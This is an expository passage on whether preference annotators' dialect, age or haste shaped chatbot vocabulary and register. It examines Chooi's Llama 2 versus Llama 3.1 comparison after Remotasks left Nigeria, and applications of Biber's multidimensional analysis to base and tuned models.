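Tuning raises the odds of the word-heavy version against the plain one by a tenth at β = 1 and multiplies them by 6.8 at β = 20. With β = 20, a model that started out writing the word-heavy version in one of every hundred answers would write it in about six. This could happen without any annotator noticing the preference, and a developer who read through the comparisons wouldn't see it either.

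The effect on any single word is smaller, because the versions differed in many words at once. If five words shared the gap equally, each would contribute 0.019, and even at β = 20 its odds would rise by only about half. Llama's use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold. Even if "nuanced" were the only difference between the versions, β would have to be about 46 to produce that increase from a 52.4% preference. Either annotators preferred some words much more strongly than the average suggests, or something other than their choices, such as the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, caused much of the increase.

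Amplification could in principle help an investigator. If Nigerians chose answers heavy in the word 52.4% of the time and Americans 51%, the two groups' choices would be almost impossible to tell apart. At β = 20, though, the odds of such answers would rise 6.8-fold in a chatbot trained on the Nigerians' choices and 2.2-fold in one trained on the Americans', a noticeable difference. But it is hard to infer the annotators' preferences from a finished chatbot, because a 6.8-fold rise could equally come from a 72% preference at β = 2, and companies seldom publish β or the starting model. Heavy use of a word therefore doesn't show that annotators liked it much, let alone that they liked it more than other people would have.

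### Place, dialect, age and haste

Juzek and Ward do not settle why their participants might have favoured these words, and each explanation they suggest would link the words to a different group of people.

Hern's explanation is that annotators prefer words common in their own dialect of English. If he is right, a model's vocabulary could in principle identify its annotators' country. But the preference could also come from the formal English that annotators learned at school. If so, word counts could not trace a chatbot's frequent use of "delve" to Nigeria, because dozens of countries teach that kind of English.

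The annotators' age is another possible explanation. Annotators tend to be young, and the participants in the second study were 30 on average. Almost all the words that chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, as happens when a younger generation favours them. Annotators in their twenties may have passed their generation's taste on to chatbots before it spread more widely, and young American annotators might have done the same.

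Annotators who must judge unfamiliar text quickly can't check whether it is right, so they may treat educated-sounding words like "intricate" and "underscores" as signs of quality. Of the possible explanations, this one would make tracing annotators hardest, because anyone in a hurry might rely on such words. Juzek and Ward find it plausible, given reports that developers often collect feedback from underpaid workers under time pressure. Their own experiment was poorly suited to detecting this effect because they paid $15 an hour, warned people who went too fast and removed the most careless, who are the most likely to judge by a few impressive words.

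Evidence from other languages also fits a general taste for formal, weighty language better than the influence of one dialect. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini complete news sentences in 34 languages and compared its words with those in the real endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 continuations and in 16 of the human ones. Verbs with the same meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese, and nouns meaning "importance" were in 20. Nigerian usage doesn't easily explain why a model overuses such verbs in Finnish. It could still be the source, because models represent languages in a shared way, and Juzek points out that a preference learned from mostly English feedback could spread to other languages.

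To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show the same pairs of abstracts to Nigerians and Americans, younger and older people, and people with plenty of time and with little. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that picks the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time from one that is indifferent, they would need about 6,800 usable ratings from each group, even if every rating were independent. At the second study's rate of exclusions, they would have to recruit roughly 670 people per group.

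## Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, before and after Nigerian annotators lost access

If Nigerian annotators shaped a chatbot's English, as Hern's explanation of "delve" suggests, a model they worked on should be closer to Nigerian English than a similar model they didn't work on. Chooi, of Harvard University, looked for such a pair among Meta's models in a March 2026 study, the most direct attempt so far to trace a chatbot's style to a named population.

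Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In March 2024, Scale AI closed its annotation platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Chooi assumed that Nigerians had worked on Llama 2 and not on Llama 3.1. This comparison is a natural experiment, meaning that an outside event, not the researcher, changes who is exposed to the supposed cause. Chooi left out Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, because Nigerians could easily have worked on it before losing access.

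### The withdrawal of Remotasks

The news site Rest of World reported the cut-off on 28 March 2024, and Gold summarised its report for the technology magazine Computerworld. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in and saw a message that Remotasks was "unable to provide service in your location". A company spokesperson blamed an administrative error for the poor communication and said the closures were for "enhanced security protocols". Remotasks had also blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

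Remotasks emailed some Kenyan workers to say it was ending operations in Kenya on 8 March and removing them from their current projects, but gave no specific reason, according to Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*. Okinyi (2024), a former Remotasks worker in Nairobi, wrote in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* that the company shut down thousands of accounts in African countries.

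### Measuring the distance between two Englishes

Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). The prompts came from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of test questions for chatbots. They included requests for a list of famous actors who began their careers on Broadway and for a travel blog post about Hawaii.

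Chooi used the roughly 400,000 words of writing in ICE-Nigeria, the Nigerian collection in the International Corpus of English, for Nigerian English, and a sample of 8.9 million words from the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), excluding speech and television dialogue, for US English.

The comparison uses two-word sequences, which linguists call bigrams. "It is not clear" contains three of them: "it is", "is not" and "not clear". Dividing the count of each sequence by the total gives its share of the text, and the shares of all sequences together form a frequency distribution. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two such distributions is

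$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of sequence *i* in one text, *q*ᵢ is its share in the other and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1.

Suppose two texts contain only the sequences "such as" and "and then". In one text the shares are 80% and 20%, and in the other they are 50% each, so the averages are 65% and 35%. The first sum is 0.078 and the second is 0.068. Their average is 0.073, and its square root is 0.27.

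Real texts are much further apart, because most two-word sequences are rare. Chooi's published distances all lie between 0.60 and 0.72, including the 0.66 between the Nigerian and American collections. The distance depends on a text's subject and type as well as its dialect. A blog post about Hawaii contains hundreds of two-word sequences that a newspaper editorial lacks, whatever the writers' nationality.

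### The published distances

Chooi subtracted each model's distance to Nigerian English from its distance to US English. A larger result means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
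| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Subtracting the base model's result from the tuned model's then gives the shift during post-training:

$$\text{Llama 2: } 0.0182 - 0.0149 = +0.0033, \qquad \text{Llama 3.1: } 0.0133 - 0.0149 = -0.0016$$

This difference-in-differences design removes anything that affects a base model and its tuned version equally. The two base models also have the same result to four decimal places, so differences in their pretraining don't explain why the tuned models differ on this measure. Chooi concluded that post-training had moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, and that Nigerian annotators were a plausible cause.

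Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English only in a relative sense, because post-training increased both models' distances from both Nigerian and US English. Llama 2 Chat is 0.0033 further from Nigerian English than its base model is, but its distance from US English grew twice as much, by 0.0066. Llama 3.1 moved much further from both, by 0.0176 from Nigerian English and 0.0160 from US English.

Both base models are closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one, before any annotator has influenced them. This is also odd, because Chooi describes the web text used in pretraining as mostly US English. The gap of 0.0149 is more than four times the shift Chooi attributes to Nigerian annotators. Evidently something other than dialect, most likely the type of writing in each collection, can bring a model's text closer to ICE-Nigeria.

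### How large is a shift of 0.003?

Chooi published no error bars or significance tests, so it is unclear whether the shifts are larger than chance would produce. The models chose words partly at random, so a second run on the same prompts would have given different answers and slightly different distances. The shift for Llama 2 is about 0.5% of the distances it is based on. A researcher could measure the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the prompts and checking how much both shifts vary. Doing the same with the documents in ICE-Nigeria would show whether a few unusual texts affect the result.

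Differences in text length are another possible source of error. A short text misses many rare sequences, which usually increases its distance from any other text. Llama 2 Chat produced about 224,000 sequences and its base model about 257,000, so the tuned model's text was 13% shorter. The two Llama 3.1 models produced almost equal amounts. The American collection is also about 17 times the size of the Nigerian one, and the effect of a shorter text on its distance from each may differ. Cutting all the texts to the same length would remove this problem.

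Base and tuned models also respond to the same prompt with different kinds of text. When Chooi asked for the Hawaii post, the base version of Llama 2 described what a good post should include instead of writing one. On the Broadway question, the base version of Llama 3.1 wrote a short paragraph about Broadway as a street and theatre district, then repeated it. The tuned models answered both requests. Part of each shift is therefore the change from rambling to answering, which is unrelated to where annotators live.

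### The missing contractions

Chooi also searched for the sequences responsible for the shifts, scoring each one by multiplying two differences. The first is the sequence's share of the Nigerian collection minus its share of the American one. The second is the change in its share during Llama 2's post-training minus the change during Llama 3.1's. A sequence scores highly if it is more common in Nigerian writing and rose more in Llama 2, or if it is more common in American writing and rose more in Llama 3.1.

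The ten highest-scoring phrases on the Nigerian side were "of the", "it is", "in the", "and the", "should be", "that the", "is not", "can be", "such as" and "by the". On the American side they were "do you", "it's a", "and a", "i was", "to a", "and then", "it's not", "trying to", "like a" and "more than".

Contractions appear only in the American list, while the Nigerian list has the full forms "it is" and "is not". Chooi relates this to research on Nigeria, where formal English is a sign of education. Some Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. If Nigerian annotators preferred answers without contractions, Llama 2 could have learned to avoid them.

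The lists fit a difference in register at least as well as one between Nigerian and American English. "Of the", "in the" and "by the" are common in reports, essays and official documents in every English-speaking country, while "I was", "and then" and "trying to" are typical of stories and conversation. COCA includes fiction, so the American sample would still have contained plenty of narrative and dialogue after Chooi removed the speech and television files. None of the 20 sequences is distinctively Nigerian or American, but the scoring favors very common sequences because it subtracts shares of the whole text. A distinctive expression that occurs a few times in a million words has almost no chance of reaching the top ten.

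Chooi says a key limitation of the study is that its Nigerian and American text collections differ in subject matter and type of writing, and reports finding no matching pair online. Without one, a chatbot that only became more formal would appear to move towards Nigerian English.

Chooi considers the objection that post-training makes all chatbots more formal, and replies that both models would then avoid contractions, whereas Llama 2 moved away from them and Llama 3.1 moved towards them. The published lists don't establish this, because the score depends only on the difference between the two models' changes. Suppose "it's a" fell from 30 to 10 per 100,000 sequences in Llama 2 and from 30 to 25 in Llama 3.1. Both models would use it less, but it would still score on the American side. Chooi doesn't give separate counts of contractions for the four models, which would show the direction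 of each change.

Even if the two models did move in opposite directions, Meta could have caused that through its instructions. Its reviewers could edit the style of the example answers written for Llama 2, and if they preferred formal prose, they would have removed contractions whoever the annotators were. Meta might then have wanted a more conversational tone for Llama 3.1. Chooi's argument rules out a tendency towards formality that affects every chatbot equally, but it doesn't rule out a developer changing its preferred tone within a year.

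Whether Nigerian annotators would dislike contractions is also uncertain. Chooi cites a 2018 survey by Ebibi and colleagues in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college used them in their writing, but argues that the survey would hardly have been worth doing if contractions carried no stigma. That may be so, but a platform like Remotasks would probably have hired young, educated Nigerians like these students. Llama 2's annotators mostly chose between answers, and people who write "it's" themselves have no obvious reason to reject an answer that contains it.

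### "Delve" in the two models

Chooi's counts of "delve" are too small to support Hern's explanation and, if anything, are evidence against it. Chooi counted two-word sequences that include "delve" or one of its forms, so a single use can count twice, once with the word before it and once with the word after.

| Text | Sequences with "delve" | Per million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12 |
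| US English | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 49 |

The word is about four times as frequent in the Nigerian collection as in the American one, as Hern's explanation requires, although the Nigerian figure is based on five sequences. But Llama 3.1 Instruct, supposedly trained without Nigerian annotators, uses the word more often than Llama 2 Chat does.

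Chooi notes that the use of "delve" nevertheless rose more steeply from base to tuned model in Llama 2, about eightfold against sixfold in Llama 3.1. The eightfold figure depends on a single occurrence in the base model's text, and a second would have made the rise fourfold. Subtracting the rates, as Chooi did for the other sequences, gives a larger rise in Llama 3.1, at 41 per million against 27 in Llama 2.

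### Did Nigerians work on Llama 2?

The comparison assumes that Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2, but no public evidence shows that they did. Chooi considers it highly likely that Scale AI was one of Meta's unnamed vendors and points out that Meta later bought 49% of the company, though that was in 2025, two years after Llama 2's release. Meta was already a customer before the purchase, which makes the assumption more plausible, but it could have bought many kinds of annotation.

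Scale AI would also have had to give the work to Nigerians on Remotasks. That platform focused on images and self-driving cars, while a sister platform, Outlier, handled data for language models. The division may not have been strict, since Scale AI's statement *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) mentions contractors around the world who support training from human feedback. But the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed annotators in several countries, associated rating chatbot answers with workers in the United States. In Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, he contrasted their pay of about $15 an hour with the one or two dollars that annotators in Kenya earned.

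The number of Nigerians who worked on Llama 2 is unknown and could be zero. Any who did might have had little influence on it, because Meta screened annotators and relied heavily on other organisations' comparisons.

It is equally uncertain that Nigerians had no part in Llama 3.1. Meta gathered preferences for it over six rounds and released it only four and a half months after Nigerian annotators lost access in March 2024, so some of the preferences may date from before then. Chooi excluded Llama 3 because Nigerians might have worked on it, but Meta could have reused any preferences they gave for Llama 3.1, which it released three months later.

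Nigerians could also do this work outside Remotasks. The Chicago company Hugo has employed at least one annotator in Nigeria, according to Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*. Some people in excluded countries use other people's accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes owners of American and European accounts who hire workers elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, and split the pay with them. Its reporter followed one offer to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts". If such arrangements are common, even a company's own records would not reliably show where its annotators live.

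Finally, Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access at the same time as Nigerians. If the cut-off did change Llama's English, the change could have come from losing any of the three groups, and English in all three countries developed mainly from British English.

### What else changed between the models

A difference in differences works only if the two things compared would otherwise have changed in the same way. Economists might estimate the effect of a new minimum wage in one state by comparing the change in employment there with the change in a neighbouring state, assuming that both would have been the same without the law. Chooi's study similarly assumes that post-training would have shifted Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 equally if the same people had annotated both.

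That is hard to believe, because Meta changed its methods so much between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. For Llama 2, it had its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. It then trained the smaller models on those answers, so the 13-billion-parameter model that Chooi tested learned partly by imitating a bigger one. For Llama 3.1, Meta relied far more on model-written answers, including more than 2.7 million for programming, and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Any of these changes could alter how often a chatbot writes "it is".

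The models also differ in size. Chooi suggests repeating the test with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is closer in size to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This would be cheap, since generating all the text for the original study took about two hours on one rented machine. But the models would still differ in their post-training data. To remove those differences, Chooi proposes starting from identical base models, giving them identical supervised fine-tuning, and then having annotators from different English-speaking populations supply the preferences.

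### Kenyan and Philippine English as a control

Chooi also proposes a test that needs no new annotators. Remotasks withdrew from Kenya but not from the Philippines, where it had many workers. The Washington Post's *Scale AI's Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay* describes one who had spent three years on the platform. The International Corpus of English has collections from both countries. If the cut-off changed Llama's style, Llama 2 should shift towards Kenyan English and Llama 3.1 away from it, as with Nigerian English. Philippine English should show no such reversal.

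This would be a better test than the original comparison with COCA, because the collections in the International Corpus of English follow a common plan for what kinds of text to include. A general move towards formal prose would then bring a chatbot closer to all of them by similar amounts. The test would still have to account for Philippine English having developed mainly from American English and Kenyan English from British. If Llama 3.1 learned more American spelling and phrasing than Llama 2, it would move away from Kenyan English relative to Philippine English, which is also what the annotator explanation predicts.

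Chooi suggests New Zealand English as a further comparison. It also developed from British English, but New Zealanders are unlikely to have made up many of Meta's annotators. If Llama 2 Chat shifted towards Nigerian and Kenyan English but not towards New Zealand English, the case for an influence from annotators would be considerably stronger. A similar shift towards all three would suggest that the method had detected British usage.

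## Biber's multidimensional analysis of base and tuned models

Chooi's comparison of two-word sequences could not distinguish a chatbot that had become more Nigerian from one that had become more formal. Multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*, measures register directly. Researchers have since applied the method, or its list of features, to chatbots and to national varieties of English.

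### From 67 counts to six dimensions

Biber analysed 481 samples of British speech and writing, about 960,000 words in all, from 23 registers. In each sample he counted 67 features, most of them grammatical. They include contractions, pronouns, past-tense verbs and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness".

Raw counts can't simply be added up, because prepositions are far more common than, say, questions and would swamp them. The analyst therefore turns each count into a rate per 1,000 words and standardises it:

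$$z = \frac{F - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *F* is the feature's rate in one text, μ is its average rate across all the texts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rate, which measures how much it varies between texts. A *z* of 1 means the feature's rate in that text is one standard deviation above average.

The next step, factor analysis, finds features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions also tend to have many uses of "I", "you" and verbs like "think", and few nominalisations and prepositions. Factor analysis replaces such a group with a single underlying variable, called a factor, and gives each feature a loading that measures how closely it follows the factor. Xiao later studied 2,500 texts from five countries in *Multidimensional analysis and the study of world Englishes* (2009). On the main factor in that study, contractions have a loading of 0.84 and prepositions −0.86.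 Like Biber, Xiao ignored loadings between −0.30 and 0.30.

A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its *z* values for the features with positive loadings, minus the sum for those with negative loadings. The researcher then names the dimension by working out what its features have in common. This takes judgement, as does choosing the number of dimensions. Biber extracted seven factors and dropped the last because only one feature had a substantial loading on it. Xiao tried every number from six to twelve and settled on nine.

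Biber's six dimensions are as follows:

| Dimension | One end | Other end | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | "I think", contractions; nouns, prepositions |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference | Explicit reference | "Here", "yesterday"; relative clauses with "which" |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Should", "will", infinitives |
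| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated while speaking | Integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "these" |

An example shows how scoring works on Dimension 1. The example uses four features, with averages and standard deviations from Xiao's main dimension, which closely resembles Biber's first. The feature rates for the two texts, a chatty email and a committee report, are invented.

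| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Email rate | Email *z* | Report rate | Report *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 12.88 | 14.64 | 27 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Verbs like "think" (+) | 14.14 | 9.88 | 24 | 1.00 | 5 | −0.93 |
| Nominalisations (−) | 21.50 | 15.17 | 10 | −0.76 | 45 | 1.55 |
| Prepositions (−) | 92.16 | 25.76 | 66 | −1.02 | 118 | 1.00 |

$$\text{Email: } 0.96 + 1.00 + 0.76 + 1.02 = 3.74, \qquad \text{Report: } -0.88 - 0.93 - 1.55 - 1.00 = -4.36$$

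The email is at the involved end of Dimension 1 and the report is at the informational end. If an editor expanded every contraction in the email, its score would fall by 1.84 points, to 1.90, which is still above average. This helps interpret the missing contractions in Chooi's Llama 2 results. A chatbot that had only learned to avoid contractions would move a short way along Dimension 1, with its nominalisations and prepositions unchanged, whereas one that had become more formal in general would change on all four features.

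### The features that change in tuned models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared how models and people continued the same texts. They took 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to podcast transcripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They asked each model to continue the first passage in the same style, then compared its continuation with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

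They compared 66 of Biber's features one by one. GPT-4o exceeded the human rate by a wide margin on these four:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Leaning on the rail, she waved" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "That he won surprised us" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisations | "robustness" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
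| Phrasal coordination | "rich and varied" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

The effect size is the average difference measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. GPT-4o also used passives that leave out who acted, such as "mistakes were made", about half as often as people did. The tuned Llama models also used all four features in the table more often than people did, while the base models were much closer to human rates.

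The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise each source from these features alone. With seven possible sources, a classifier was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. In tests with only two sources, classifiers usually distinguished tuned models from people with an accuracy of 93–98%. For base models, one type of classifier was only about 75% accurate.

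The test favours base models, because they are trained to continue text. But the tuned Llama models started from the same base models, so something in post-training, or in the way tuned models respond to instructions, must have changed their style. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and the tuned Llama models could differ because of annotators' preferences or because of the tasks their developers used in tuning. They say the companies' documentation is not detailed enough to determine the cause.

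Some of the differences between the two families can't come from annotators' choices in post-training, at least on Llama's side. Both GPT-4o models join clauses with words like "and" less often than people do, while the Llama models do so more often. GPT-4o also uses more words like "barely" and "nearly" than people do, and Llama uses fewer. The base versions of Llama 3 already have Llama's habits, before any annotator has compared their answers, so these differences are not good evidence of two different workforces.

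The models also seem to use words in the wrong register. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its continuations. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the overused words are normal in fiction but stand out because the models also use them in news and academic prose. A dialect word would stand out to outsiders even in fiction.

### Shifts by dimension and genre

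Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, scored texts on all six dimensions. They had 16 models continue passages from a collection of contemporary British writing, with several prompts and settings, and did the same in Czech. People's style also drifts within a text, so they compared each model's shift with the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. On average, the second part scored 1.5 points closer to the informational end of Dimension 1 than the first.

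Most models moved the English texts towards informational prose on Dimension 1, explicit reference on Dimension 3 and non-abstract style on Dimension 5. They matched the human texts fairly well on Dimensions 2 and 6. The shifts were largest and most consistent on Dimension 3, where the models stated what human writers left to context.

Base models came closest to the human style. The closest was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, whose continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, matched the human style especially well on Dimension 3. It still shifted significantly on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4, but by similar amounts in every genre. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some passages, and its scores for these clustered around −30 on Dimension 1. An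 average over all its texts would mix these failures with its ordinary style.

Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat mode with its completion mode, which simply continues a text. On the first two dimensions, the two modes differed mainly in fiction, such as mystery and romance, while news and academic texts scored about the same in both. A dialect should affect most of what a person writes, so a change largely confined to fiction looks more like a change of register. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI had already trained the completion version on human feedback.

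Prompts can also change a chatbot's style considerably. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its English shifted by a similar amount in every type of text. Its style then resembled GPT-4's more than its own under a short prompt. Annotators had no part in this change. Part of the gap between base and tuned models may also come from prompting, because only the tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text.

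Milička and colleagues used a different set of eight dimensions for Czech, where the models were much further from human writing. Even the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift as large as that of the worst models in English. They attribute this to the small share of Czech in training data, so a large departure from human style need not come from annotators. They could not compare true base models with tuned ones in Czech because none of the base models wrote usable text.

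### Seven tuned models in five registers

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families on conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. The prompts described a situation, and the model had to infer the appropriate style. A model that continues a human passage can copy the passage's style. The human texts all date from before ChatGPT's release.

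For each register, they compared 600 texts from a model with 600 from people, using all 67 features and a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are human texts, *y* and *y*′ are texts by the model, and *k* measures how similar two texts' features are, from 1 for identical down to nearly 0. The bars stand for averages over all pairs. If the model wrote just as people do, a human text and a model text would on average be as similar as two texts from the same source, and the result would be close to 0. A model that always produced the average human mixture of features would still get a result above 0, because its texts would resemble one another more than human texts do.

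Comparing two samples of human text almost always gave a value below about 0.0025. All seven models exceeded this in all five registers, by the widest margins in conversation, where every model was less involved than people. The models used longer words than people in every register, and nearly always used more nominalisations and participial clauses. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little.

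Which model wrote most like humans depended on the register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, came closest in research papers and how-to articles. A ranking of models by closeness to Nigerian English could also change with register, so a result from one register, or from an unspecified mixture like Chooi's prompts, might not hold in another.

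Nieth and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why Apertus was usually closer to human writing than Llama 3.3. Apertus's developers tuned it on about 4 million examples, while Meta used more than 10 million for Llama 3.3. But the two models also differ in design and in the web text they were trained on, and the study included no base models, so it can't separate these possible causes.

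### National varieties compared with registers

None of these studies compared chatbots with the English of a population that might have supplied the annotators. They show that tuned models favour noun-heavy, informational prose, but not whose prose it most resembles. Indian English might seem a good candidate, because Xiao found it the most informational of five national varieties in nearly every register and described its style as "nouny".

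Xiao used the British, Indian, Hong Kong, Philippine and Singaporean collections of the International Corpus of English, each with 500 texts in the same 12 registers. This shared design let Xiao compare how much style varies by country and by register. On the main dimension, the published *F* value, which compares differences between groups with differences within them, is 19.37 for country and 859.20 for register.

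*F* values depend on the number of groups, but they can be converted into approximate shares of the total variation. This means multiplying each one by its degrees of freedom, which are 4 for five countries, 11 for twelve registers and 44 for their combinations. The remaining 2,440 degrees of freedom represent differences between texts from the same country and register. The share for country is then

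$$\frac{19.37 \times 4}{19.37 \times 4 + 859.20 \times 11 + 3.20 \times 44 + 2440} \approx 0.006$$

Country therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the variation on this dimension, and register for about 78%. A slight change in a chatbot's register could outweigh the whole difference between Indian and British English, so a noun-heavy style is very weak evidence that a chatbot's annotators were Indian. The Hong Kong, Philippine and Singaporean texts were also so similar on this dimension that one could hardly use it to tell those three populations apart.

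Other dimensions are more promising. Xiao's fifth dimension, which covers infinitives and words like "will", "can" and "if", is the only one of the nine with a higher *F* value for country than for register. British texts scored highest in every printed register, and Indian texts scored lowest in most registers. When the *F* values are converted in the same way, country accounts for about 6% of the variation and register for 11%. Single features can also differ sharply between countries. In private conversation, Hong Kong speakers used the particles of phrasal verbs, such as the "up" in "give up", less than half as often as British speakers.

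Studies of more countries also find that register matters most. Kruger and Van Rooy's *Register variation in written contact varieties of English* (2018) analysed published writing in 16 varieties and found that register was the strongest factor, though variety also made a significant difference. In Bohmann's *ICE corpora, register, and omitted variable bias*, which covers ten national collections, the type of text usually predicted style at least ten times better than the country did. Bohmann also found that apparent differences in grammar between countries became less significant once he accounted for register.

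Kruger and Van Rooy's results show that the effects of register and nationality could easily be confused. Varieties of English that developed in contact with other languages had fewer involved features than native varieties, and many non-native varieties had more markers of formality. A chatbot that moved towards formal, impersonal prose would therefore move towards the English of many countries at once. That shift might suggest that its annotators learned English as a second language, but it could not show that they were Nigerian.

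The choice of countries also affects which variety looks unusual. *How stable are multivariate findings about register variation across varieties of English?* (Frenken, Evert and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier comparison of New Zealand, Jamaica and Hong Kong. In the original, Jamaican and Hong Kong texts varied more than New Zealand ones between speech-like and writing-like styles, which made them look like departures from a native norm. When Frenken and colleagues added six more countries, speech in all six varied about as much as in Jamaica and Hong Kong, so New Zealand was the exception. Researchers trying to trace a chatbot's annotators could also mistake an unusual variety for the norm if they compared the chatbot with only two or three varieties.

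Neither Xiao nor Frenken and colleagues included an African country. In *Register differentiation in East African English*, Van Rooy, Terblanche and colleagues applied Biber's full method to the region. They found as much variation between registers as Biber had, as well as stylistic features particular to the region. Researchers could therefore use the same method to look for Kenyan annotators' influence.

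### A study that no one has published

No published study appears to have compared a reward model, or matched base and tuned models, with several national varieties of English register by register, though the materials to do so exist. A researcher would start with an open model whose developers released both its base and tuned versions, and with collections of English texts from different countries that share a design. Both versions of the model would continue the openings of human texts, such as business letters and how-to articles, with the same number of openings from each country so that no country had an advantage.

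For each register *r*, the researcher would calculate two lists of differences in standardised features. The first, *m*ᵣ, is the tuned model's average minus the base model's. The second, *v*_{c,r}, is the average for country *c* minus the average for all countries in that register. The cosine of the angle between them shows whether tuning moved the model in that country's direction:

$$a_{c,r} = \frac{m_r \cdot v_{c,r}}{\lVert m_r \rVert \, \lVert v_{c,r} \rVert}$$

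The result runs from −1, for a move directly away from the country's English, to 1, for a move directly towards it. Any chatbot that became more formal would still appear to move towards the English of a country whose writing is formal in every register. The researcher would therefore need to remove the general differences between formal and casual registers and check whether any similarity to one country remained. If it remained in letters, instructions and news, dialect would be a more plausible explanation than register.

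A reward model would need a slightly different test, because its scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. The researcher could have it score many answers to each prompt and check whether the scores rose with the features that distinguish, say, Nigerian instructions from American ones. The test would still work only if annotators prefer the kind of English they write.

The size of the national collections would limit either test. Xiao's figures imply that two countries' average scores on the main dimension typically differ by about 0.27 of the standard deviation among texts of one register. A researcher would need more than 200 texts per country in that register to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, but the standard design of the International Corpus of English has only 20 instructional texts per country. Combining several dimensions and registers would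 help, as would collecting more human text.

The method would also need a test with a known answer. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes preference data that could provide one. Its developers used grammatical rules to rewrite the preferred answers in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, producing 11,800 to 18,400 pairs for each variety. If the method couldn't tell which variety had shaped a model trained on such data, it would be very unlikely to detect a slight preference among real annotators. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on real annotators, because the rules put dialect grammar directly into the preferred answers, whereas annotators can only choose among the answers a model gives them.

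Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) and *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) scored reward models on standard and African American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on American and British forms.

The closest attempt is by Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), who tested whether models answer people in their own variety of English in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and six other varieties, including British English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and Nigerian Pidgin, with formal and informal versions to control for register. They then tested ten open models at successive stages of post-training. They did not use Biber's dimensions or compare the answers with national collections of text, and they drew no conclusions about annotators.

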